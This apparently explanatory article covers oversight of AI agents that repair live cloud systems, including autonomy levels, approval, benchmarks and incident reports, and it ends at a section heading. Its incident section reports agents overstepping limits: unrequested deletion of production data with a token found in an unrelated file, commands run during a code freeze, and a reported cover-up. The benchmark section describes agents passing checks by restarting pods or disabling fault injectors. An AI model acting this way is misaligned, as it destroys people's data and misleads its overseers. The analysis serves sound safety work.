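# Oversight of AI agents that repair live cloud systems: policy engines, human approval and its withdrawal

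## What does an operations agent do, and what can it change?

An operations agent is an AI system that investigates faults in running online services and, in some cases, repairs them. It uses a language model to choose which tools to call. These tools are programs that fetch measurements, search logs, restart a server or change a setting. Engineers call services with real users "production" to distinguish them from test systems, where a mistake does little harm. The main products of 2026 are Google's AI Operator, which Google runs on its own infrastructure, Amazon's AWS DevOps Agent (since renamed AWS Ops Agent), and Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, Google's name for the work of keeping large services running.

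The agent works from telemetry, the data that a running system emits about itself. Metrics are numbers over time, such as memory in use or requests per second. Logs are lines of text that programs write as they run. Traces follow a single request from one service to the next and show how long each step took. When a metric crosses a threshold, monitoring software sends an alert to the on-call engineer, whose turn it is to respond at any hour.

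Teams set service-level objectives (SLOs) in advance. An SLO is a target such as "99.9% of payments complete within one second", and the shortfall it allows is the error budget. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey by Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), defines an incident as a period when a service breaks such an objective or credibly threatens to. A remediation is an action meant to restore the service.

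Large services usually consist of several programs that call one another over the network. An online shop, for example, may run checkout, payments and search as separate programs, each in several identical copies. A container packages one such program with everything it needs to run. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for managing containers, groups them into pods (one or more containers that start and stop together) and places the pods on machines called nodes. Engineers normally specify a desired state, such as six copies of payments at version 41, instead of starting pods by hand. Programs called controllers keep comparing that state with what is running and correct any difference. If a pod fails, for example, a controller starts another.

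A single pod is easy to replace, which is one reason people try a restart first. This also means that a repair has to target the right level of the hierarchy, as Zhao and colleagues point out. If an agent kills a pod whose program is faulty, the controller will start a new pod with the same faulty program.

### A payment service runs out of memory

The survey gives a small example that illustrates most of the difficulty. A team releases a new version of a payment service. It keeps objects in a cache with no size limit, so its memory use grows. The program pauses for garbage collection, when it looks for memory to reclaim, and payment calls slow down. The checkout service gets no answer in time and sends its calls again. These retries add load to the already slow payment service until latency violates the SLO and an alert fires.

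By then the alert is some distance from the cause. In the survey's terms, the alert is a symptom, abandoned orders are the impact, and the release configuration is a cause that somebody could act on. Zhao and colleagues define a root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain where an operator could have intervened. It need not be the first event or the component with the most abnormal measurements. Retries and queues can make an affected service look more abnormal than the component at fault, so an investigator who ranked services by how abnormal they looked might well start with checkout.

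The two obvious repairs are restarting the payment pods and rolling back the release. A restart empties the cache and lowers latency for a while, but the fault is still in the release, so memory begins to fill again. A rollback returns the service to its earlier version and removes the cause. Even after a rollback, the survey counts recovery as complete only when the SLO and the downstream queues have returned to an acceptable state.

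### From alert to repair

An agent handles such a case by going round a loop. An alert starts it. The agent queries telemetry, forms a hypothesis about the cause, and runs further queries that would tell that hypothesis from its rivals. It then proposes an action, carries it out (or waits for a person to agree), and checks whether the service has recovered. If not, it goes back to the evidence. Zhao and colleagues write the choice at each step *t* as

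*d*ₜ ~ π(*B*ₜ, *O*₀:ₜ, *G*ₜ, *K*ₜ, *T*, *P*), where an action *a*ₜ must lie in *A*ₜ(allowed).

Here π is the agent's method of choosing a decision *d*. *B* is its current view of the candidate causes, *O* everything it has observed so far, *G* the map of which services depend on which, *K* stored knowledge such as written procedures and past incidents, *T* the catalogue of tools, and *P* the policies and permissions. The decision may be a query, a test, an action, an escalation (handing the matter to a person) or a stop. *A*(allowed) is the set of actions the agent may take without a new human decision. Better evidence sharpens *B* and so changes what the agent will choose, but it does not change *A*(allowed), even when the agent is certain of its diagnosis.

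Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, a guide to the Azure agent, gives the example of an alert for high memory use on a web service at 3:47 a.m. The agent finds that memory use has climbed to 94% over two hours. It finds no recent deployment, but there is a record of a restart fixing a similar problem in January. The agent proposes a restart, the engineer clicks Approve, memory use drops to 42%, and the agent reports that the incident is resolved.

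The payment service's memory climbed for hours and had done something similar before, which looks a lot like a fault that restarts keep hiding. The agent's final check measured only the symptom. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a similar check with a waiting period in Google's AI Operator. After a repair, the agent waits for a set period, finishes if the alert has cleared, and otherwise investigates again and forms a new plan. If it cannot find the cause, or the case falls outside its safe operating limits, it escalates to an engineer and posts its investigation so far. A restart of the payment service could still pass this check if the waiting period is shorter than the time the cache takes to fill.

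### What the agent can change

Agents use the same interfaces to the cloud as engineers. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists four: code libraries, typed commands, web portals, and infrastructure-as-code, in which files declare what should exist and a tool works out the steps. All four ultimately make the same few kinds of call to the cloud provider, to read, create, update or destroy a resource. Microsoft's agent uses typed commands. It can run any Azure command that its account's permissions allow, except some that Microsoft blocks outright. By default, the account is read-only.

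Reading is the mildest class of action because it doesn't change the service. It can still do harm. Microsoft blocks every command for Key Vault, Azure's store of passwords and keys, because the commands could expose credentials.

The next action is a restart, for which Microsoft's sample approval request lists 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. A restart also wipes whatever the program held in memory, which in the payment example includes some of the evidence. Scaling means adding copies or capacity. It costs money and is usually easy to reverse, though adding payment pods with the same endless cache would only delay the problem. In a similar AWS example, the agent traces a burst of server errors to a database that is rejecting writes after a recent code deployment. It suggests either adding capacity, which would accommodate the new behaviour, or a rollback, which would remove the new code.

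Draining traffic means taking one location out of the load balancer, the component that spreads requests, so that other locations serve its users. Papapanagiotou and colleagues use draining to show that an action's risk depends on when it is taken. A drain may be low-risk on an ordinary day but high-risk during a regional peak, when the remaining locations have little spare capacity. They also warn that if dozens of changes have gone out since the last good version, rolling back to it may remove bug fixes and security patches.

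Configuration changes are the broadest class and include changes to timeouts, network rules, feature switches and permissions. Their blast radius, the share of the system that an action can affect if it goes wrong, ranges from one service to all of them. Microsoft's examples of commands that modify Azure include one that creates a role assignment, which grants new permissions.

Deleting data is the hardest change to reverse, because nobody can restore the data without a backup. The Azure agent refuses every delete and remove command and sends the user to the web portal instead.

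This ordering is rough, and an action's name is a poor guide to where it falls. In Kubernetes, deleting a pod is a common way to restart it, because a controller replaces it at once, but deleting the storage attached to the pod may destroy customer records. Yang and colleagues describe a harmless-looking update, changing a virtual machine from the "standard" type to the cheaper "spot" type, that requires the engineer or tool to destroy the machine and build a new one. Anyone who writes limits for an agent therefore has to consider what a command does to a particular resource at a particular time, as well as the command's name.

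### From runbooks to agents

Automated repair is older than language models. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026), written from inside Microsoft's Azure networking group, traces its stages. At first, engineers logged in to devices and typed commands from experience. Then they wrote the procedures down as runbooks, and later turned the runbooks into scripts that carried out a fix once a person had chosen it. Scripts accumulate, often without a clear owner or much testing, and can become a hazard themselves. The network Malik describes had 847 runbooks, about 60% of them partly automated, and some 3,000 incidents a day. Rule-based repair then removed the person from known cases by having the system take a set action whenever a set condition holds. Such rules are fast and predictable, but they fail in situations that the people who wrote them did not foresee. For example, a rule that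 restarts any service above 90% memory would restart the payment service all night if its memory use kept passing that limit.

Machine learning was first used to advise engineers. Early models scored telemetry for anomalies, and later ones used the map of dependencies to rank likely causes, but most followed the same fixed path for every incident. A language-model agent chooses each query based on the last answer, so the same symptom can lead to a restart on one day and to extra capacity on another. Microsoft rightly presents this as an advantage over scripts, but it also means that nobody can list in advance everything the agent might try, as one can with a set of rules. Malik describes a different failure at each stage: engineers who receive too many machine recommendations begin to ignore them, and autonomous agents without firm boundaries drift into actions that nobody has validated.

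### Who decides

What an agent may do without asking is separate from what it is able to do, and can be divided into five levels of increasing autonomy. With *advice only*, the agent summarises evidence that a person has picked and makes recommendations from it, and the person does everything else. With *read-only investigation*, the agent picks its own queries but changes nothing. With *action after approval*, it prepares a change and carries it out once a person agrees. With *bounded autonomy*, it may act without approval, but only by taking listed actions within set limits. With *full autonomy*, it plans and carries out multi-step repairs, including for incidents that no procedure covers, and sees them through to recovery.

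Google's levels and those in the survey by Zhao and colleagues both run from L0 to L4, and the numbers do not match.

| Authority | Google's level | Level in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | L1 | L1 |
| Read-only investigation | L1 | L2 |
| Action after approval | L2 | L3 |
| Bounded autonomy | L3 | L4 |
| Full autonomy | L4 | none |

In both schemes, L0 is below the lowest agent level. For Google it means that engineers do the work by hand, and in the survey it means a program that only scores or ranks the data someone supplies. L3 is easy to misread because an L3 agent at Google acts on its own in well-defined cases, while one in the survey must wait for a person. Describing a level in words is therefore safer than giving only its number.

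Google's AI Operator needs an engineer's approval for critical operations but has bounded autonomy for minor incidents, which Google extends based on measured success and can revoke. AWS (2026) released its agent for general use on 31 March. According to AWS's *Document history*, it added a guide on 25 August to "directed actions", the changes that an operator asks the agent to make. For each change, the agent proposes the exact operation, its target and the steps for undoing it, and AWS promises that "nothing runs until you approve". Azure SRE Agent can work either with approval or autonomously. According to Microsoft's *Run modes*, Review, in which the agent asks first, is the default and the recommended setting for production incidents, but customers can switch particular triggers to Autonomous.

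Microsoft also reports that its own teams run more than 1,300 of these agents, which have mitigated over 35,000 incidents. The count alone does not show how much of this work was autonomous, since an agent in Review mode can also mitigate an incident. The research systems mostly have less authority. Of the 22 that Zhao and colleagues audited, only two had authority to change anything.

Three kinds of limit apply when an agent tries to change a system. The first is rules, of which account permissions are the simplest kind. A policy engine, which is software that receives a description of a proposed action and returns a decision from written rules, can make finer distinctions, such as allowing a rollback of the payment service but no change to its database. The second is reversibility, which means restricting the agent to actions that someone can undo and trying a change on a few pods before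 the rest. The third is human approval, where the agent waits until an engineer has accepted, changed or rejected its proposal. None of these limits replaces the others. In the Azure product, for instance, an engineer's approval does not by itself give the agent access to a resource. Someone must also have granted the permission already, or grant it temporarily at that point.

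## How reliable are these agents when they may act?

How tight those limits need to be depends on how often an agent's repairs work and what happens to users when they fail. Researchers have published much more about how well agents diagnose faults than about how well they repair them. The repair figures also vary widely. The best agent on one 2026 benchmark fixed 78.5% of its problems, while the best method on another fixed 2.4%.

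### Grades of evidence

Zhao and colleagues grade evidence by how a team tested a system, regardless of how well the system did.

| Grade | Kind of test | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | None: a concept or proposal | The design is feasible |
| E1 | Benchmark, with prepared data or deliberately injected faults | How systems compare on those faults |
| E2 | Replay of real production incidents after the event | The same, on a realistic mix of incidents |
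| E3 | Deployment or user study | People use the system |
| E4 | Controlled comparison in production that measures recovery and side effects | The system improves outcomes |

For products, the important gap is between E3 and E4. Microsoft's count of 35,000 mitigated incidents is E3. It shows that teams use the agent, but there is no comparison group, so the incidents might have ended just as quickly without it. Replay can't show how a service would have responded to a repair nobody tried at the time, so it suits diagnosis better than repair.

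A grade also covers only the component that the team tested. For example, RCACopilot's data collector runs in production, but that does not raise the grade for the diagnoses its language model makes from the data.

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen only advise, and six are limited to read-only investigation. Only two, Nissist and STRATUS, can change a system, and neither has E4 evidence. Nissist works from written troubleshooting guides, carrying out the steps its software supports and leaving the rest to the on-call engineer. Its developers tried it with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, which counts as E3 evidence. STRATUS repairs faults on its own and can undo its changes, but its results come from benchmarks.

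None of the 22 prepares a change and then waits for approval, which is how AWS's agent works and how Microsoft recommends running its own in production. This may be only because the audit excluded marketing claims and vendors have not published proper evaluations. Either way, the audit has no evidence on the arrangement that these vendors' customers are most likely to use.

Evidence becomes scarcer as agents gain authority, partly because experiments on repairs expose real users to any that go wrong. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a review of 185 works that also covered computer networks. The evidence was fairly strong for reading and diagnosis, but much less complete for changing configurations and acting unattended.

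### Narya, the one controlled result

The only E4 result that Zhao and colleagues found in the wider literature comes from Narya, a Microsoft service that uses no language model. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes how Narya protects virtual machines (VMs), the software computers that Azure's customers rent. A physical server, or host, runs many VMs, which go down when it fails. Narya tries to predict which hosts will fail and move the VMs off them first.

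It predicts host failures using 51 hand-written rules and a model that looks for signs of failure within the next seven days. It then picks from a short list of responses that engineers defined in advance. It can steer new VMs away from the host, move running VMs elsewhere with barely a pause (live migration), restart the host's operating system while preserving the VMs, send the host for repair, or do nothing.

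The engineers did not know which response was best for each kind of warning, so they had Narya run experiments on live servers. In an A/B test, it assigns each flagged host to one of the responses effectively at random and counts the interruptions that follow. The assignment comes from a hash, a scrambled number that the software computes from the host's identifier and the experiment's name. A host that sets off the same warning twice therefore gets the same response both times, and its lingering fault can't muddy both groups. The measure is the annual interruption rate:

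AIR = (VM interruptions ÷ total VM running time in days) × 365 × 100

Narya compares responses by the number of interruptions that 100 VMs would suffer in a year. It includes interruptions on the hosts that receive moved VMs, so a response doesn't look better just because it moves the problem to other hosts. Once one response is clearly better, Narya applies it to every flagged host. Some experiments instead use a bandit algorithm, which assigns more hosts to the better response as results come in but keeps trying the others on a small share of hosts.

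In March 2020, across nine experiments, Narya cut interruptions by an estimated 26.2% compared with a fixed policy that engineers had tuned for years. Choosing the best available response every time would have cut them by 35.4%. Both percentages cover only interruptions caused by the hardware faults that Narya targets, not all interruptions on Azure. The 26.2% estimate is for one month, and the monthly estimates for 2020 mostly lie between 20% and 40%. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a fifteen-month comparison, but fifteen months is how long Narya had been running when Levy and colleagues wrote.

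About one in five of the hosts Narya flagged did not have the suspected fault, and it missed about half of the failures. It could still help because several of its responses do little harm to a healthy host, and because the experiments weeded out responses that did not work. One response that did not work was the restart that preserves VMs, which engineers tried on hosts reporting disk-controller errors. A few offline tests had gone well, and the team expected it to help. In production it failed on all 51 hosts where it was tried, because they did not meet the conditions for starting it.

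Engineers stayed involved because a count of interruptions doesn't capture everything that bothers customers. They analysed the experiments, updated the system and watched for support tickets. Microsoft's successor to the system, Azure Failure Prediction & Detection, has been in operation since 2024. In *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues credit it with a further cut of more than 36% in reboots.

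It is uncertain how far this carries over to language-model agents. Narya handles the same few warnings repeatedly, with hundreds to thousands of requests a day, and chooses from a handful of responses. An agent that investigates a different incident each time does not have such repeated cases. But it does repeat some actions, especially restarts, and a team could test those in the same way.

### Gains when a person still acts

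The best evidence on how language models affect outcomes comes from tools that leave the action to an engineer. Google's incident software offers the on-call engineer one likely cause, with links to the evidence and steps for checking it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues A/B-tested these suggestions and report that the suggestions cut the mean time to mitigate, Google's measure of time to recovery, by 10%. This evidence is close to E4, but they give no figures for side effects, such as engineers following a wrong suggestion.

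Papapanagiotou and colleagues also report a reduction of about 44% from investigation dashboards, which gather the relevant graphs, past incidents and written procedures for each case. This figure is harder to interpret because it applies to "supported incidents", presumably those for which product teams have built automated checks, and these may well be the more familiar ones. They also describe no control group. They give no comparable figure for the repairs AI Operator makes itself, although Google has run it on thousands of incidents.

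### One problem at a time

Most reliability figures for repairs by language-model agents come from benchmarks. Two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, run an application on a live test cluster, break something and ask an agent to deal with it. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *SREGym* that a program that only restarts pods repeatedly can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems. The restarts clear the alert but leave the fault in place, as they would in the payment service with the endless cache. In both benchmarks, an agent can also find and switch off the program that injects the fault.

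SREGym, their harder version, has 90 problems, ranging from a wrong port number to disk errors and overloads that sustain themselves after the original trigger has passed. For each problem, the software deploys an application on Kubernetes, simulates user traffic and introduces the fault. The agent has 30 minutes to submit a diagnosis and then a repair. A language model grades the diagnosis on nine yes-or-no questions, and it agreed with a human expert 95 times in a sample of 100. A program checks the repair by testing whether the fault is gone and the service is healthy.

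Clark and colleagues tested STRATUS and two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with three runs per problem. Several of them had also helped to build STRATUS. These are the results in a quiet environment:

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% |
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% |
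| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% |

Different agents had the top scores for diagnosis and repair, and the scores in the last column are lower than either. Agents often fixed a fault that they had misdiagnosed. STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 did so in 61.5% of the cases where its diagnosis was wrong. Sometimes an agent noticed that the service was still failing and tried something else, as a good engineer would. In other cases it matched a symptom to a familiar fix that happened to work. An engineer who had to approve such a fix would have been given the wrong reason for it.

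Clark and colleagues also ran every problem with "noise", brief disturbances that were unrelated to the fault and cleared up by themselves. Every agent made fewer correct diagnoses, and Claude Code's rate fell to 62.6%. The agents tended to seize on the first plausible anomaly, and in several cases they found evidence of the real cause but discarded it because it did not fit. Repair rates were generally less affected, though the rate for STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 61.1%.

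Unfamiliar faults lowered the agents' success rates more. Codex got both diagnosis and repair right in 57.8% of runs on 34 problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench, but in only 15.4% on 13 problems of kinds that those benchmarks lack. Claude Code dropped from 60.8% to 28.2%. When a disk intermittently failed to read, the agents blamed the application's error handling in every run and never examined the disk. Thirteen problems is a small sample, though, and Claude Code did better on them with noise (48.7%) than without, probably by chance.

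### Sixty faults in an hour

An on-call engineer rarely gets one labelled problem at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with overlapping, unannounced faults. It introduces about sixty faults into a running application over an hour, with around six active at once and ten or eleven at the peak, then continues monitoring for another half hour. Every two minutes it starts the agent afresh, gives it all the alerts so far and its own saved notes, and allows it 110 seconds. Each fault lasts four to twelve minutes before the benchmark removes it.

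An agent's score combines three stages:

Score = 100 × (1 − *d*/2) × the average over all faults of (*a* + *ab* + *abc*)/3

For each fault, *a* is 1 if the agent has linked the fault's alerts to an incident, *b* is 1 if it has named the responsible service and the faulty item (such as a setting or a release), and *c* is 1 if it has repaired the fault in time. Otherwise they are 0. If the agent attempts even one forbidden operation, *d* is 1 and the whole score halves. Because the terms multiply, a repair adds nothing to the score unless the agent has also linked the alerts and named the service and item. An agent that linked every fault's alerts correctly and did nothing else would score 33.3.

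Keep-agent scored highest of the ten methods, with 41.3, almost entirely from grouping and locating. No method repaired more than 2.4% of faults while they were active. The one that did best on repairs was a runbook, a fixed table of alerts and actions with no language model, which came second overall with 33.5. Keep-agent also uses fixed rules for most of the grouping and calls a model only once per round. A method called RAG, which uses the same model and the same kind of call but not those rules, scored 23.5.

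So fixed structure helped a great deal. This fits an earlier result in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, where a system that followed written procedures located 64.0% of faults and an agent free to choose its own steps located 35.5%.

Most of the agents that acted did so on the right service but applied the wrong remedy. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, took 46 actions with the model Kimi K2.5, 44 of them on faults that it never repaired. In another run, Claude Code correctly identified a service with a bad release, which needed a rollback. It first tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the benchmark's policy layer rejected. It then rolled back the release, but the benchmark removed the fault two minutes later, before the rollback could take effect.

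Some agents may have left users worse off. Tian and colleagues compare the amount of failed or slow traffic in each run with the amount in a run where no agent acted. With RAG, this traffic was 150.5% of the no-action level using Kimi K2.5 and 93.5% using GPT-5.6 Luna. The measure is noisy. ORBIT, an agent that never changed anything, should have scored 100% but scored 92.8% and 98.6% with the two models. Small differences therefore mean little, but the 150.5% result is probably too large to be explained by noise.

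Agents also changed services that the incident could not have affected. These changes made up 34.9% of ReAct's actions with GPT-5.6 Luna and 21.7% with Kimi K2.5. On one extra schedule of faults, the Kimi K2.5 figure reached 59.3%. The policy layer allowed all of these actions. It confined agents to the benchmark's own resources but had no information about which services were relevant to the incident.

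No agent attempted any of the three forbidden operations: reading a secret, deleting the benchmark's namespace (the section of the cluster that holds the application) and editing the benchmark's rules. This is only limited reassurance, because the list was short and none of the operations was among the 19 tools on offer, so an agent would have had to find another way to perform them.

### Why the scores are so far apart

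The most obvious explanation is the choice of models. Tian and colleagues chose cheap ones because they expected companies with many alerts to do the same, and they kept each run under $8. Neither Kimi K2.5 nor GPT-5.6 Luna was the most capable model available. Models stronger than those tested in SREGym are also available now, so neither set of scores shows the best that agents can do today.

But differences between models can't account for most of the gap, because both benchmarks used Kimi K2.5. In SREGym, it repaired about 40% of problems as part of STRATUS. In SRE-Marathon, no method using it repaired more than 2.3% of faults. The agents around the model also differed, but Tian and colleagues provide a closer comparison. They gave ReAct, still with Kimi K2.5, shorter runs in which faults stayed in place until the end. It repaired 50% of faults when there were five and 18.3% when there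 were ten, compared with 0.6% in the full marathon. Its score for grouping alerts fell much less, from 80% to 69%.

The short runs also differed in other ways, including the time between rounds, and Tian and colleagues do not treat them as a controlled measurement. Still, limited time and overlapping faults look like the main causes. In SREGym, an agent has half an hour to work on a fault that persists until it is repaired. In SRE-Marathon, an agent has about three rounds of 110 seconds during a fault that lasts six minutes, and it must divide them between that fault and several others. A repair that involves building a new version of the program can take minutes by itself.

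Real operations probably fall somewhere in between. Sixty faults an hour in one application is far more than a normal team would see, and Tian and colleagues say they set the rate that high to stress the agents. Real faults also don't disappear after twelve minutes, so an agent that took twenty would still be useful. On the other hand, SREGym tells the agent that there is a problem, whereas in production noticing the problem is part of the work. The results also depend on luck. ReAct's score on one application in SRE-Marathon ranged from 7.3 to 20.1 across three schedules of faults, so a gap of a few points between two methods there is weak evidence that one is better.

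### What a score can justify

A benchmark score helps a team compare agents and rule some out. An agent that repairs 40% of single faults in a quiet test cluster is not ready to repair anything unattended, and a team can learn that with little effort. SREGym's diagnosis scores are also a fair reason to let the better agents investigate and make proposals, since an engineer can check a diagnosis and a wrong one mostly wastes time.

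A high score is much weaker evidence for letting an agent act alone. Suppose an agent solved all 90 of SREGym's problems. Even if these were a random sample of a company's incidents, the agent's true failure rate could be as high as 3.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, because an agent that fails that often still has a one-in-twenty chance of solving all 90 (0.967⁹⁰ ≈ 0.05). On the Azure network that Malik describes, which has some 3,000 incidents a day, that rate would mean about 100 failed repairs daily. The problems are also limited to faults that researchers could reproduce in a test cluster, so they are not a random sample.

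A success rate also shows little about how an agent fails. SREGym marks a repair as failed whether the agent did nothing or broke a second service. That difference matters more to a team deciding on permissions than a few percentage points in the success rate.

The score also applies only to one combination of agent, model, tools and setting. In SRE-Marathon, RAG appeared to harm users with one model but helped them slightly with another. Zhao and colleagues report that every metric in ORCA-bench, another 2026 test of on-call agents, changes when source code is available. A vendor that switches to a new model therefore needs to test the agent again, even if the new model is better on average.

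To justify letting an agent act unattended, a team would need experiments like Narya's, run on one kind of action at a time. It could send a random half of a service's memory alerts to an automatic restart and the other half to an engineer, then compare the time to recovery and how often the alert came back within a week. Even with Azure's number of servers, the experiments that Levy and colleagues completed took a median of 29.5 days to find a winner. The longest took 140 days, and two never found one. A company that sees a certain fault once a month would wait years for an answer. For rare incidents, a team may never get controlled evidence, and would have to justify letting an agent act by showing how little damage a wrong action could do.

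## What has gone wrong when agents changed live systems without review?

Most of the known cases involve coding agents, which write and run software for a developer, rather than agents built for operations. These coding agents had access to production systems. They often run on a developer's own machine and can use any passwords and keys stored there, whereas Microsoft's Azure agent starts with a read-only account. The cases are therefore better evidence of what an agent can do when access controls are loose than of how often operations agents cause outages. Nearly all the accounts also come from people with something at stake, such as a customer who lost data or a vendor defending its product.

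### PocketOS loses its database

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and its hosting company, Railway, both published accounts, so the sequence of events is unusually clear.

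Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage attached to a service, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an API token, which a program uses in place of a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, which turned out to hold the production data. By Crane's account, this took nine seconds.

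When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession. A language model generates such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, although the guess it describes fits what happened.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could do anything else. Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had the widest scope Railway offers, covering everything in the customer's account. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful, but Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, and concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious.

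Both could be largely right, because Railway's narrower tokens limit where a token works, while Crane wanted to limit what it could do. A token confined to staging would have prevented this deletion. But a token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete production storage, since the only finer permissions Abdelwahab describes are for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.

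The other missing check was a delay. Customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in Railway's web dashboard, but a deletion through the API, the interface for programs, took effect immediately. This behaviour was documented. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked Railway to restore a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

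PocketOS eventually got all its data back, according to Abdelwahab, who said the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway also had off-site copies for disasters. But at first the newest copy Crane could recover was three months old, and he found that Railway kept the customer's backups in the same volume as the data. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers arriving to collect cars and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

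Measured from detection, recovering the data took well over a day. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later he was still waiting to hear whether recovery was possible. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out.

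Crane blames both Railway and Cursor. Cursor's documentation describes guardrails against destructive actions, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules for the project. These rules were text given to the model with its task, and nothing enforced them. One rule the agent quoted afterwards forbade destructive *git* commands, which act on a code repository, so read literally it did not cover a request to delete storage. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that the cause was a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permitted token, together with an old part of the API that lacked the delay.

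Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and has also delayed the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own connection for AI tools, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of operations. These restrictions limit an agent only if it has no other way to reach the system, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent can't "go rogue" there is too strong. The PocketOS agent bypassed the safer routes that already existed by sending requests directly with a token it had found on disk.

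### Cost Explorer and Kiro

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, was interrupted for 13 hours. The *Financial Times*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. According to a summary of that report in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

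Amazon attributes the disruption to "user error", meaning a misconfigured role (the set of permissions a person or program acts under). It says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about the disruption. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said that the region was in mainland China, that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

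Amazon calls the interruption brief, but its published reply does not give the length. The *Financial Times* reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but according to The Decoder, Amazon said the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. This suggests that something did happen, perhaps to an internal system.

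It is also unclear from Amazon's published account whether anyone reviewed the change. An AWS spokesperson, quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, said that Kiro requests authorisation before every action by default. If that setting worked, either an engineer approved the change or someone had configured Kiro to act without approval. In the first case, the change was reviewed and human approval failed to stop it.

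Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have done the same damage. The agent still matters because, if the press account is correct, Kiro chose the deletion that the excess permissions made possible. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access, so it evidently saw a need for a second person as well as a corrected role.

### Cases with thinner records

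In July 2025, a startup founder reported that a coding agent from Replit, which lets people build software by describing it, had deleted his company's live database. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) add in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* that the agent had run unauthorised commands during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The freeze was presumably only an instruction, because the commands would have failed if someone had removed the agent's permission to write to the database. The founder also reported that the agent tried to cover up the deletion, according to Gil (2026) in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*. A cover-up would have made the damage harder to assess, because he would have been relying on the agent to describe it.

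A case at DataTalks.Club, an online community for machine learning engineers, is closer to operations work. Alexey Grigorev, who runs it, was using the agent Claude Code to move one website onto the same infrastructure as another. The Blaze reports that a file tracking the infrastructure was missing and that Grigorev uploaded it partway through. The agent then announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, and it deleted everything the file covered. The command is part of Terraform, an infrastructure-as-code tool, and deletes every resource listed in the tracking file. Grigorev attributed the deletion to relying on the agent too much.

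Gil also mentions two reports from July 2026 about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A Brazilian developer posted that the model had deleted his entire production database, and the investor Matt Shumer posted that it had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Both are users' own accounts on social media, though Shumer included a screenshot of the model's reply acknowledging a serious loss of data.

In one widely reported case, it is unclear whether an AI agent was involved. The Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* cited unnamed sources who said the production company behind the reality series *The Challenge Sverige* let an agent into the server holding the finished edit, and that the agent deleted the whole season (relayed by Örn, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, 14 October 2026). The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical failure" but knew nothing about an agent. It moved the premiere from November to 2027.

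TV4 then investigated and concluded that human error was the cause. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports TV4's finding that no AI was involved. TV4 has an interest in protecting its supplier, but nobody has published a log or named the agent, so this should not count as an agent incident unless better evidence appears. In both accounts, the season was lost because the backup failed. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to start again.

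### What 547 bug reports show

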